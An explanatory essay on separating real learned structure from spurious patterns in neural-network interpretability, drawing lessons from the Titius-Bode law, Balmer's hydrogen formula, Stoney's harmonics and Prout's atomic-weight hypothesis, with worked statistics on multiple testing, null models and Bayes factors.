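# How to tell real structure from imagined patterns inside neural networks

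## What a pattern inside a network is, and how it can mislead

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a very large number of additions and multiplications. Its designers choose the layout of those operations, called the architecture. Training sets the numbers used in them, called weights, by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the outputs. The trained network often works very well, but nobody wrote down how it works. Interpretability is the study of how it works, and mechanistic interpretability does this by examining the weights and the intermediate results of the calculation.

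Researchers who look inside neural networks keep finding patterns. For example, the months of the year may lie on a circle, cities may be arranged as they would be on a map, or one combination of numbers may rise whenever a text is angry. Some of these patterns are part of what the network learned. Others come from luck, the texts the researcher used, the method of analysis, or the researcher's own hopes, and a plot doesn't always show the difference. Judging such a finding requires some vocabulary and careful use of the word "real".

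### What researchers look at

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer reads the list and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this (leaving out some rescaling) roughly as

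h(new) = h(old) + attention + MLP

where h is the token's list, "attention" is what the layer's attention heads bring over from other tokens, and "MLP" is what a second block then computes from the token's own list. The list that a layer produces for one input is an *activation*. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, so the word "film" in "I loved this film" has 12 activations of 768 numbers each.

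Early researchers read those numbers one at a time, looking at single neurons, the network's smallest units. They found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is why researchers became interested in combinations of neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews this history.

A *direction* is a weighted combination of an activation's numbers. For an activation of three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and a direction with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), the score along the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. Researchers hope that such a score tracks a concept. One simple way to find a direction for sentiment is to take the average activation over positive film reviews and subtract the average over negative ones. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023)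 used this method and four others to find directions for positive and negative feeling in GPT-2 and in Pythia, another family of language models.

A *probe* is a small model that learns to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. Given the 768 activations for each of several hundred labeled reviews, for example, it might learn to output the probability that a review is positive. The weights of a linear probe form a direction, so probing is also a way to find directions. But because the probe is itself trained, what it can predict depends on the probe as well as on the network.

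With a probe, the analyst has to name the concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without that. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the dictionary's directions and nearly all the z's are zero. For activations of 768 numbers, a dictionary eight times that size has 6,144 items, of which perhaps 32 are active on any one token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active items, but it doesn't reward items for being meaningful. The items are called *latents*, and training doesn't label them. To label latent 4,071, an analyst or another language model reads the texts on which it is most active, notices that they all complain about endings, and writes down "disappointing endings". Sharkey and colleagues treat such descriptions as hypotheses that still need to be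 validated separately.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts proposed to carry out a particular behaviour. Tigges and colleagues describe a circuit of nine attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete simple film reviews. Some heads copy the tone of emotional words to the position of the word "movie". Other heads take the tone from there, and directly from the emotional words, and copy it to the last position, where the network predicts the next word.

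The word "feature" also causes trouble, because researchers apply it loosely to directions, latents and the concepts behind them. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Under that definition, calling a latent a feature makes a claim about how the network works, which is easy to do without noticing.

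### Pareidolia, and why interpreters are prone to it

Pareidolia is seeing a meaningful pattern that isn't there, such as an animal in a cloud or a man in the moon. People are more likely to see a pattern when they expect one. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reviews research in which observers who were led to expect faces or letters reported seeing them in about a third of images of pure noise.

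Imagined patterns are easy to find in neural networks partly because activations have so many dimensions. If three dots on a sheet of paper are not all in a line, a straight line can separate the red dots from the blue however they are coloured. The same holds for 769 points in 768 dimensions, except in rare arrangements. So if an analyst takes the 768-dimensional activations of 600 reviews and labels them by tossing a coin, there will be a direction that sorts all 600 correctly. On new reviews, that direction will do no better than chance. A perfect fit to the original examples is therefore very weak evidence of real structure, however impressive it looks on a plot.

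An analyst can also try every layer, several methods of computing a direction, several ways of averaging over the tokens of a text, and SAEs of several sizes. Each choice is reasonable, but together they give hundreds of chances to find a pattern, and a paper has room to report only a few of these attempts.

A plausible label for a latent is easy to accept, because there is no known correct answer to check it against. Someone who has read twenty texts and thought "irony" will probably find the twenty-first ironic too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists distinguishing accurate explanations from artefacts of human-imposed narratives among the field's key challenges. Using a language model to do the labelling may not help. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people on two correlation tasks and a conspiracy-belief task,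 and most of the models were more inclined than the people to see relationships that were not there. Those tasks are quite different from labelling latents, so the result is a reason for suspicion more than a measurement of the problem.

How neat or strange a pattern looks is weak evidence of whether it is real. An explanation of a network can look valid without describing what the network computes, which researchers call an *interpretability illusion*. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake and reject a real pattern because it looks strange. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers as on a clock, starting again after the highest one. Its method used Fourier transforms, a mathematical technique involving waves, and researchers made sense of it only in retrospect. An analyst who trusted only familiar-looking patterns would have rejected it.

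### Three questions inside the word "real"

Somebody who claims to have found real structure in a network may be answering any of these:

1. Is the pattern stronger than chance would give, after all the searching?
2. Did training put it there, or would the input data, the architecture or the analysis produce it anyway?
3. Does the network use it to produce its output?

In an invented example, an analyst has a 12-layer language model and a set of film reviews, half of them positive. The analyst uses five methods to find a direction at each layer, which gives 60 directions. The analyst then keeps the direction that best separates positive from negative on new reviews.

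Suppose there are only 20 fresh reviews and the winner gets 15 right. That is 75 per cent, which sounds decent. A useless direction, one that amounts to guessing, gets 15 or more right about 2.07 per cent of the time. But the analyst tried 60. If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one useless direction does this well is

1 − (1 − 0.0207)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.71

A result like this would turn up about seven times in ten with nothing there to find, so the direction fails the first question.

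Now suppose the best direction classifies 164 of 200 fresh reviews correctly, or 82 per cent. If all 60 directions classified reviews at random, the best would typically get about 116 right. This rules out luck, and the analyst writes that the model has learned to represent sentiment.

A colleague then repeats the procedure on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. It gets 156 of the 200 reviews right, or 78 per cent. This can happen because each word enters the network as its own list of numbers, and even if those numbers are random, averaging them over a review keeps a rough tally of which words occurred. Words like "wonderful" are more common in positive reviews and words like "dull" in negative ones, so a direction can use that tally to separate the reviews even though the network has learned nothing. The trained network gets only 8 more reviews right, about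 the gap that luck alone produces. The pattern is real in the data, since reviewers do use different words for films they like, but it is almost no evidence of what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar case with real film reviews and BERT, an older language model from Google.

Change the numbers once more. The trained network now gets 186 right (93 per cent) and the random one still gets 156. Training has clearly contributed something. To find out whether the model uses it, the analyst has the model complete the phrase "Overall, the film was" and checks whether "good" or "bad" comes out as likelier. The model's verdict matches the review 90 per cent of the time. Then the analyst removes the direction, replacing every activation h with

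h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v is the direction, scaled to length one, and h · v is the score along it. The verdicts are now right 89 per cent of the time. Removing a random direction has the same effect. For this task, at least, the model gets along without the pattern that the analyst found in it. One possible reason, which Barez and colleagues give, is that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

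Results on actual models tend to be less clean. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen2.5 language models. Probes using eight emotion directions told positive tweets from negative ones with about 89 and 91 per cent accuracy. Removing those directions lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random removals of matched size did. The difference was statistically significant, so the directions can't be called unused, but it was far smaller than the probes' accuracy would suggest.

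Removal tests can also mislead. If a network holds a second copy of the information, removing the copy it was using changes nothing. *Parasite Features* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which an intervention creates the appearance of a causal relationship that the network does not have.

A network can depend on a pattern that training did not create, so of the three questions, answering the one about use does not settle the one about training. The analyst could read the word tally equally well from the trained and the random network. If removing it from the trained network cuts the share of correct verdicts from 90 per cent to 65, that network depends on the tally even though training did not create it. Training created the later processing that uses the tally. An analyst who asked only about training would discard an important finding. Asking only about use would also mislead them,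 because they would credit the network with discovering something that was already in the text.

### Grades of "real"

A pattern can be real in a weaker or stronger sense, and analysts should specify which they mean. The 82 per cent result supports the modest claim that these activations separate positive from negative reviews. The claim that training gave the network a representation of sentiment requires the comparison with the random network. The claim that the network relies on this direction when it judges a film requires the intervention, and holds only for the task that the analyst tried.

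Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance from causal role, since an analyst can know that a part matters without knowing what it does. If removing the direction spoils the verdicts, the direction might carry approval, strength of feeling, or little more than the presence of the word "bad". Removal would give the same result in all three cases, so the name given to the direction needs its own evidence.

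The grade someone needs depends on their purpose. A company that wants to flag angry messages can use a probe that reliably detects anger in new messages, whether or not the network uses that information. Barez and colleagues defend using probes for detection for largely these reasons. Someone who says that a model knows where Paris is, or that it is planning to deceive, is making a much stronger claim and needs a higher grade.

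The first check is to state the claim and count everything that was searched, because nobody can do this honestly after seeing the result. Hiding the expected result from the analyst belongs at the same stage for the same reason. Next comes a comparison with an untrained network, which is quick and can rule out a finding in an afternoon, and then a look at the shapes that the data or the plotting method produce on their own. If a pattern survives these checks, it is worth the work of changing it to see whether the network's behaviour changes too. After that come repeats with other training runs, other data and other analysts, and finally tests of predictions that would hold only if the pattern were real. Astronomers and chemists encountered the problem that the first check guards against in columns of numbers, long before neural networks existed.

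## What past number patterns teach: planetary distances, hydrogen lines and atomic weights

People found simple rules that fitted the distances of the planets from the Sun, the colours of light that hydrogen emits, and the weights of atoms before anyone knew a cause. These three rules, each based on a short list of numbers, are useful here because later work has mostly settled what they were worth. The hydrogen rule was right. The atomic rule was wrong, although there was a real and important regularity behind it. The planetary rule picked up a regularity that probably exists, but for a fairly dull reason that has little to do with the rule.

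### The distances of the planets

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Daniel Titius pointed out a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, and Johann Elert Bode made it famous a few years later. Astronomers measure these distances in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. In those units the Titius-Bode law is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on outwards. Mercury ought to have n = −1, which would put it at 0.55 AU, much too far out. Users of the law therefore give it n = −∞, which makes the second term vanish and leaves 0.4. The only reason for doing this, as Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, point out, is that it fits better.

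| Body | Law (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres (asteroid belt) | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |
| Pluto | 77.2 | 39.5 | +96% |

When Titius wrote, astronomers knew of no planet beyond Saturn and nothing between Mars and Jupiter. People began to take the law seriously after Uranus was discovered in 1781, 2 per cent away from the next distance in the series. Bode urged astronomers to look for a planet in the gap between Mars and Jupiter, and Ceres was found there in 1801. The law therefore fitted two bodies that nobody knew about when Titius proposed it.

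Neptune, discovered in 1846, was far from the distance the law predicted. Pluto happens to lie close to that distance, so some versions of the table skip Neptune and put Pluto in its place. By 1898 the logician Charles Sanders Peirce was using the law as an example of fallacious reasoning.

The success with Ceres is also weaker evidence for the law than it looks. An astronomer who didn't know the law, and assumed only that a planet divided the gap between Mars and Jupiter into two equal ratios, would have calculated √(1.52 × 5.20) = 2.81 AU, almost exactly the law's answer. Ceres supports the idea that the distances of successive planets from the Sun have a roughly constant ratio, but it provides very little evidence for the constants 0.4, 0.3 and 2.

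### A Bayes factor for a fitted rule

Statisticians later tried to calculate how much the planets support the law. Their tool was the *Bayes factor*, which is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another:

Bayes factor = P(data, if the law holds) / P(data, if the null model holds)

The null model describes how the planets would be spaced if no law governed their distances. The probability of the observed distances under the law is harder to calculate than it looks when the law has adjustable constants, because the analyst has to average over all the values the constants might have taken before anyone saw the data. Using only the best-fitting values would overstate the evidence for the law, since those values were chosen to fit the data.

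An invented planet shows how both lines matter. Suppose a law puts a planet between 19 and 21 AU, and astronomers find it there. One null model allows the planet to be anywhere from 0.2 to 50 AU on a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios get equal room, so that a planet is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 AU as between 10 and 20. The probability of landing in the right range is then

ln(21/19) / ln(50/0.2) ≈ 0.018

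and if the law makes the same result certain, the Bayes factor is 1/0.018, or about 55.

Under another null model, each planet lies between 1.5 and 3 times as far out as the one before. If the previous planet is at 10 AU, the new one must fall between 15 and 30 AU. The probability of hitting the right range rises to 0.14, and the Bayes factor drops to about 7. Suppose the law also had an adjustable constant, so that its supporter would have accepted any of 20 equally plausible versions, only one of which puts the planet in the right place. The numerator of the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observation if the law is true, then falls from 1 to 1/20. The Bayes factor becomes 2.8 with the earlier, looser null model and 0.35 with this stricter one, under which the same planet is now evidence against the law.

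This is more or less what happened in the real dispute, which Hayes and Tremaine review. In 1969 the statistician I. J. Good compared the law with planets scattered at random on a logarithmic scale. He counted the asteroid belt as a planet, left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, and divided the result by 5 as a penalty for these omissions. The resulting Bayes factor was between 300 and 700 in favour of the law.

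The penalty of 5 was a guess. There are 120 ways to leave three bodies out of ten, which would suggest a much larger penalty, but only 4 if the omissions have to come from the ends of the list, as Good's did. It's hard to say which count is fairer, which is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for a rule with exceptions.

Two years later Bradley Efron, another statistician, criticised the null model. The gaps between neighbouring planets get larger on the way out, except between Neptune and Pluto, so Efron proposed a null model in which the gaps always increase. With that model, the Bayes factor fell to 1.6. A Bayes factor of 500 would raise a prior probability of 1 per cent for the law to about 83 per cent, while Efron's would raise it only to 1.6 per cent. Efron commented that a statistician is brought to "the far edge of the known world" by fitting a three-parameter curve to ten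 points with three exceptions.

Efron's null model assumes that the gaps between planets always increase, but nobody had a physical reason to expect this. Hayes and Tremaine found that only 0.4 per cent of their random systems met that condition when they put no other restriction on the planets. A null model that already contains most of the pattern will make any law look unnecessary. To settle the matter, researchers had to work out what planetary systems look like when only ordinary physics constrains them.

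### Four thousand random solar systems

Hayes and Tremaine generated solar systems by computer, each with nine planets at random distances between 0.2 and 50 AU, again on a logarithmic scale. They then threw away every system in which two planets were too close together, since such planets disturb each other's orbits and the system does not last. They tried nine versions of this rule, from no restriction to a very strict one, and collected 4,096 systems for each. Under the strictest version, the computer had to generate about 2,800 systems for every one it kept.

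The spacing condition matters because the room a planet needs grows with its distance from the Sun. A common measure of that room is the Hill radius, roughly the distance within which a planet's own gravity dominates the motion of small bodies near it:

Hill radius = r × (M / 3M☉)^(1/3)

where r is the planet's distance from the Sun, M its mass and M☉ the Sun's mass. A planet twice as far out therefore needs twice as much room. Suppose for simplicity that every planet keeps others out of a zone from r(1 − V) to r(1 + V), with the same fraction V for all of them. If the zones just touch, then

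next r × (1 − V) = r × (1 + V)

so each planet is (1 + V)/(1 − V) times as far out as the last. With V = 1/3, that ratio is exactly 2. The distances double, as in Bode's law, although nothing in the set-up mentions doubling. Real planets don't pack this tightly, so the ratios vary, but the stricter the spacing condition, the closer a random system comes to constant ratios.

The typical size of the ratio also has a simple explanation. If nine planets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a range whose outer limit is 250 times its inner one, the ratio would be about 250^(1/10), or 1.74. In 1913 the astronomer Mary Blagg found that a ratio of 1.73 fits the real planets better than 2 does. Hayes and Tremaine chose their range to resemble the Solar System's, so the match is hardly a prediction, but it does suggest that the ratio needs little further explanation.

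Next they fitted the curve a + b × cⁱ to each system, with i numbering the planets, and allowed the random systems the same adjustments that astronomers had made for ours. A fit could leave out up to three planets, in any combination, which gives 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130 possibilities. It could also add an empty place in the widest gap, like the one between Mars and Jupiter, which doubles the number to 260. For each system they kept the best fit of each kind.

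With no exceptions and no spacing condition, the Solar System fitted several times better than the average random system. As the spacing condition became stricter, that advantage disappeared. With one gap and three omissions, the Solar System's error was again far smaller than the random average, by a factor of 10 to 30. But averages can hide a lot, and even in the Solar System's best comparisons around 4 per cent of the random systems fitted better still. Using a rough formula of Efron's, Hayes and Tremaine turned that into a Bayes factor:

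(1 / (4 × 0.04)) × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 4.2

That is far from 300. They also argued that even this comparison favours the law, because astronomers had picked these exceptions, one gap and a few omissions, to suit our own planets. Another solar system might look just as regular if its inhabitants could choose exceptions to suit its own planets.

They concluded that stable planetary systems tend to have regular spacing, and that Bode's law reflects little more than that. They did not quite prove this, because their spacing conditions are crude substitutes for real stability, and they only conjectured that following the orbits for billions of years would produce systems as regular as ours. Still, a null model that includes some physics is a much better test of the law than either Good's or Efron's.

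### Looking for the planets that the rule predicts

Other stars have planets too, so the relation can be tested outside the system that inspired it. In 2013 Timothy Bovaird and Charles Lineweaver applied a looser version to stars with four or more known planets, in which each planet's orbital period is a fixed multiple of the one before and each star has its own multiple. They reported that 94 per cent of the systems that seemed complete supported such a rule. Where a system fitted worse than the Solar System does, they inserted hypothetical planets to improve the fit. They also predicted planets beyond the outermost known ones.

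In *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, Huang and Bakos (2014) searched for 97 of the predicted planets around 56 stars. They used data from the Kepler space telescope, which detected planets by the slight dimming of a star when a planet passed in front of it. They found five candidates near the predicted orbital periods and one that the relation had not predicted.

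The search found five of the 97 predicted planets, but it would have missed many even if all 97 existed, because many planets never pass in front of their star as seen from the Earth and others are too small to notice. After allowing for this, Huang and Bakos expected about 15 detections, or about 10 if small planets are more common than they first assumed. If detections are independent, the chance of five or fewer is about 0.3 per cent when 15 are expected and about 7 per cent when 10 are. The shortfall is therefore evidence against the predictions, but its strength depends heavily on how common small planets are.

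At least one of the rule's successes is weak evidence for it. The star KOI-719 had known planets with periods of 9.0 and 28.1 days, and the rule predicted two more between them, at 14 ± 2 and 20 ± 2 days. Huang and Bakos found one at 15.8 days, within the first predicted range. But the two ranges together cover 43 per cent of the gap on a logarithmic scale, so a planet placed there at random would have had nearly an even chance of matching the prediction.

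Astronomers found a planet within its predicted range around another star, KOI-1336, but including it made the system's overall fit slightly worse. The unpredicted planet, around KOI-733, made its system's fit much worse.

Huang and Bakos also tested the insertions in a way that does not depend on how many planets Kepler missed. After adding the hypothetical planets, they compared the systems that had needed insertions with those that hadn't. If the insertions were right, the ratios between the orbital periods of neighbouring planets should have been similar in both groups. The ratios differed (p = 3 × 10⁻¹¹), and the inserted planets produced too many near 3 to 2.

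The relation still has defenders, and papers in its favour appeared in 2020 and 2023. Any defence has to address the comparison that Hayes and Tremaine introduced, by showing that real planetary systems are more regular than other systems that could survive. Showing that they are more regular than random numbers is not enough, since that is easy to do and almost nobody disputes it.

### The lines of hydrogen

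Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, which a prism separates into coloured lines. By 1871 the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured four of them very accurately. Johann Jakob Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher of nearly 60, found the rule behind them. He took up hydrogen after complaining to a friend that he had run out of things to do. According to ChemTeam's *The Balmer Formula*, he enjoyed numerology and had reconstructed the temple described in the Book of Ezekiel. Given this background, an observer in 1885 could reasonably have expected his rule to be meaningless.

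Balmer noticed that the four wavelengths were close to 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of a single number, 364.56 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Those fractions don't look like a series. But 4/3 is the same as 16/12, and 9/8 is the same as 36/32, and after that change the tops are 3², 4², 5² and 6², with each bottom smaller than its top by 4. This gives

wavelength = 364.56 nm × m² / (m² − 4)

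for m = 3, 4, 5, 6. For the red line, for example, m = 3 and the formula gives 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.208 nm, while Ångström had measured 656.210.

Balmer then put m = 7 into the formula and got a line at the edge of the visible range. He knew of no such line. Eduard Hagenbach-Bischoff, a friend at the University of Basel, told him that other scientists had already seen it, along with several more in the ultraviolet, and gave him the measurements.

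| m | Fraction | Formula (nm) | Measured (nm) | Used to find the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 656.208 | 656.210 | yes |
| 4 | 16/12 | 486.080 | 486.074 | yes |
| 5 | 25/21 | 434.000 | 434.010 | yes |
| 6 | 36/32 | 410.130 | 410.120 | yes |
| 7 | 49/45 | 396.965 | 396.9 | no |
| 8 | 64/60 | 388.864 | 388.75 | no |
| 9 | 81/77 | 383.498 | 383.4 | no |
| 10 | 100/96 | 379.750 | 379.5 | no |
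| 11 | 121/117 | 377.024 | 376.75 | no |

Other scientists already knew of the last five lines, but these lines had played no part in finding the formula, so they were as good a test of it as newly discovered lines would have been. The formula's errors are larger for these five than for the first four, and all have the same sign, which might have worried a careful reader. But measurements by different observers disagreed by more than these errors. For the red line alone, published values ranged over 0.6 nm. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johann Jakob Balmer* (2008), later investigators found that the formula, with a slightly different constant, represented the whole series with unusual accuracy.

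Nobody knew why it worked until 1913, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies. They are proportional to −1/n², where n is a whole number. When the electron drops from level m to level 2, the atom gives off the difference in energy as light. Light of higher energy has a shorter wavelength, so

1/wavelength = R × (1/2² − 1/m²)

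where R is a constant. Turning this upside down gives

wavelength = (4/R) × m² / (m² − 4)

which is Balmer's formula. The modern value of R makes 4/R equal to 364.5 nm. Bohr could also calculate R from the charge and mass of the electron and other constants that physicists had measured separately. The one number that Balmer had been free to adjust was no longer adjustable.

Balmer correctly guessed that there might be other series of lines, with another whole number squared in place of the 4, and experimenters later found such series in the ultraviolet and infrared. But he was wrong to use the same constant for all of them. LibreTexts' *The Hydrogen Spectrum* gives the general formula as R × (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²), which means that the constant in Balmer's formula has to change from one series to the next. With the old constant, the first line of the series for n₁ = 3 would be at 833 nm, but it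 is actually at about 1,875 nm. Balmer's formula was very accurate within its own series but unreliable for others, at least until somebody understood the cause.

### The harmonics that came before Balmer

Others saw simple fractions in spectra before Balmer did. Physicists expected an atom to vibrate like a string or a bell, and a string produces harmonics, whose frequencies are whole multiples of the lowest one. Several physicists therefore looked for lines whose wavelengths were in simple ratios.

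There are so many simple ratios that some pairs of wavelengths will match one by chance. Between 0 and 1, there are 773 different fractions that use no number above 50. Suppose an analyst accepts a match when the ratio of two wavelengths comes within 0.0001 of one of these fractions. The fractions then cover about 15 per cent of all possible ratios. An element with ten lines has 45 pairs of lines, so about seven pairs would match some fraction even if the wavelengths were random. With a few dozen lines, an analyst could find enough of these chance matches to fill a page.

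In 1881 the physicist Arthur Schuster tested the harmonic ratios against what chance would produce and showed that the approach was inadequate. Even so, ChemTeam quotes him as concluding about spectra that "Most probably some law hitherto undiscovered exists". In *On a New Law Connecting the Periods of Molecular Vibrations*, in December 1896, Schuster wrote that these attempts had failed before Balmer led the way.

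Hydrogen shows why that was a sensible thing to think. Before Balmer, the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney had described three of its visible lines as the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of one slow vibration. With Ångström's measurements, this means multiplying each wavelength by its harmonic number and checking that the answers agree:

- 656.210 × 20 = 13,124.2
- 486.074 × 27 = 13,124.0
- 410.120 × 32 = 13,123.8

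They agree to about 1 part in 30,000, which is much too good to be luck, but the theory behind the match was wrong. Balmer's fractions for these lines are 9/5, 4/3 and 9/8, which all happen to give exactly 36 when multiplied by 20, 27 and 32. The remaining visible line has the fraction 25/21, so it would need the harmonic number 36 × 21/25 = 30.24. A string's harmonic numbers must be whole, so this line doesn't fit the theory, and Stoney's list left it out.

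Stoney had found part of Balmer's rule but attributed it to the wrong mechanism. The omitted line, one exception among only four, was the best clue that something was missing. An analyst who treated it as a nuisance would have kept the wrong theory.

### Atomic weights and whole numbers

In 1815 the English physician William Prout published an anonymous paper in which every element's atomic weight was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. He went on to suggest that the other elements might be made of hydrogen. *Prime Matter*, Le Moyne College's annotated edition of Prout's papers, shows how he arrived at such neat numbers. Hydrogen weighed 1.25 on Prout's scale. He rounded the published weight of phosphorus from 17.4 to 17.5, or 14 times hydrogen, but admitted that some experiments had given a figure nearer to 20, or 16 times hydrogen. Calcium had two published analyses, and Prout used the one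 that led to a whole multiple and mentioned the other in a note.

The experiments were careful for their time, but too imprecise to be likely to contradict Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. An error of 1 per cent in the weight of an element 40 times as heavy as hydrogen is 0.4 in either direction, so the true value could be anywhere in a range 0.8 wide, and most ranges that wide contain a whole number. For a weight near 200, the same percentage error gives a range that always contains several.

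Better measurements refuted the hypothesis that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas set out to confirm it but reported in 1860 that the weights were not whole multiples. Chlorine's weight, near 35.5, was an obvious problem. Some chemists tried to save the rule by using a half or a quarter of hydrogen's weight as the unit. But every number lies within 0.125 of a multiple of a quarter, so almost no measurement could refute the quarter-unit version.

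Even so, more of the exact weights were close to whole numbers than chance would likely produce. In *On the tendency of the atomic weights to approximate to whole numbers* (1901), the British physicist Robert Strutt estimated the probability of such a coincidence at about one in a thousand.

A similar calculation can be done with today's atomic weights. Of the 18 elements from helium to calcium, leaving out carbon because it defines the modern scale, 14 have weights within 0.1 of a whole number. A random weight would have a 1 in 5 chance of being that close, and the chance of 14 or more being that close is about one in 4.5 million. With a tolerance of 0.05, only 8 of the 18 qualify, and the chance of getting at least that many is about one in 5,800. The tolerance changes the answer by a factor of nearly 800, which is a reason not to take either figure too literally, but luck is a poor explanation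 at both tolerances.

So chemists had a rule that was certainly false and a regularity that was almost certainly real. The solution was to question an assumption both sides shared, that all atoms of an element weigh the same. Aston (1922) writes in *Isotopes* that chemists had been forced to choose between this assumption and Prout's hypothesis, and that giving up the hypothesis was "as wise in principle as it was wrong in fact".

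Francis Aston was the British physicist who built an instrument that could sort atoms by mass. In Aston (1919), in *The Constitution of the Elements*, the first results included more than forty atomic and molecular masses, all of them whole numbers on a scale with oxygen at 16. Chlorine turned out to be a mixture. As Aston, in *Isotopes and Atomic Weights*, reported the following year, it gave lines at 35 and 37 and no trace of one at 35.46, the weight that chemists had measured. A mixture of 77 per cent of the lighter kind and 23 per cent of the heavier has exactly that average:

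0.77 × 35 + 0.23 × 37 = 35.46

*Isotopes* are atoms of the same element with different masses. Many light elements consist almost entirely of one isotope, so their average weights are close to whole numbers. Elements like chlorine are mixtures of isotopes, and their average weights fall between whole numbers.

Even then, Prout's rule held only in a changed form. Hydrogen weighed 1.008 on Aston's scale and was the only exception to the whole numbers. If hydrogen is the unit, as in Prout's papers, oxygen weighs 16/1.008, or 15.87. Each whole number is the total number of protons and neutrons in the atom's nucleus. These particles have nearly the same mass and lose a little of it when they bind together. Prout was right that atoms contain a common building block, but that block is not the hydrogen atom, and atomic weights are not exact multiples of hydrogen's.

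### What told the rules apart

| Rule | Fitted freely | Exceptions | Typical error in the numbers that fit | What happened with other numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titius-Bode | three constants | Mercury, Neptune, Pluto | a few per cent | Uranus and Ceres fitted, Neptune did not |
| Stoney's harmonics | one wavelength, three whole numbers | one visible line of four | 1 in 30,000 | the fourth line did not fit |
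| Balmer's formula | one constant, plus the form | none in the visible lines | 1 in 40,000 | five more lines fitted, then the whole series |
| Prout's multiples | one unit | numbers rounded to fit | about 1 per cent | exact weights did not fit |

Balmer's formula was convincing more because it matched precise measurements than because it was elegant. Suppose one line sets the constant, and the other three could have fallen anywhere in a range of 250 nm. The probability that all three fall within 0.01 nm of the three places given by an unrelated formula is about 3 × 10⁻¹². If Balmer had tried a thousand such formulas, the chance of at least one false match would still be only about three in a billion. If Ångström had measured the lines only to within 5 nm, an accuracy of about 1 per cent, the same thousand attempts would produce a false match about one time in three. Balmer's formula would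 still have been true, but its match with the measurements would have been little reason to believe it.

Stoney's three hydrogen lines agreed nearly as well as Balmer's four, closely enough to rule out chance, but that did not make his vibrating-string explanation correct. The same goes for whole-number atomic weights. A very small p-value indicates that something is causing the regularity, but not that the analyst's explanation is right. An analyst who has found a precise pattern in a network can easily take the first as proof of the second.

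An exception does not always mean that a rule is bad. Balmer made something like an exception in the second paper, on twelve hydrogen lines, by blaming the measurement when one line was about 0.4 nm away from the formula. Anyone could check this excuse by measuring again, but dropping Neptune from the planets that Bode's law covers leads to no further test. If an interpreter says that a direction in a network tracks anger "except in sarcastic texts", it is fair to ask what new sarcastic texts would prove the exception wrong.

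Testing the rules on new cases helped to separate them, but Bode's law also fitted new cases, and those successes misled people for decades. A successful prediction is stronger evidence when rival explanations would have got it wrong. A rule that set equal ratios between neighbouring planets' distances would have led an astronomer to Ceres just as well, whereas no rival rule in 1885 gave the ultraviolet hydrogen lines that Balmer's formula did.

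The hardest choice was the null model. Bode's law looked very well supported when compared with random numbers, and Good made no obvious mistake in the arithmetic. But that comparison ignored the fact that stable planetary orbits must be spaced in proportion to their distance from the star. The regularity was real, but it had a general cause that would produce much the same spacing around other stars. For a pattern in a neural network, an untrained network can serve as the null model, as randomly generated stable planetary systems did here.

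None of these calculations uses the actual number of formulas tried, because it is unknown. Balmer wrote of having reached the formula gradually, which suggests earlier attempts, but did not say how many, so the thousand used above is made up. The measurements Balmer used were so precise that the true number hardly matters, but for a pattern that fits to within a few per cent, as Bode's law did, it could determine whether the fit is good evidence of real structure.

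## State the claim first and count everything that was searched

Nobody knows how many formulas Balmer tried, but an analyst searching a neural network can count the tests they run. The count matters because a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null model were true, applies to a single test chosen in advance. It is much weaker evidence when that test was picked as the best of thousands.

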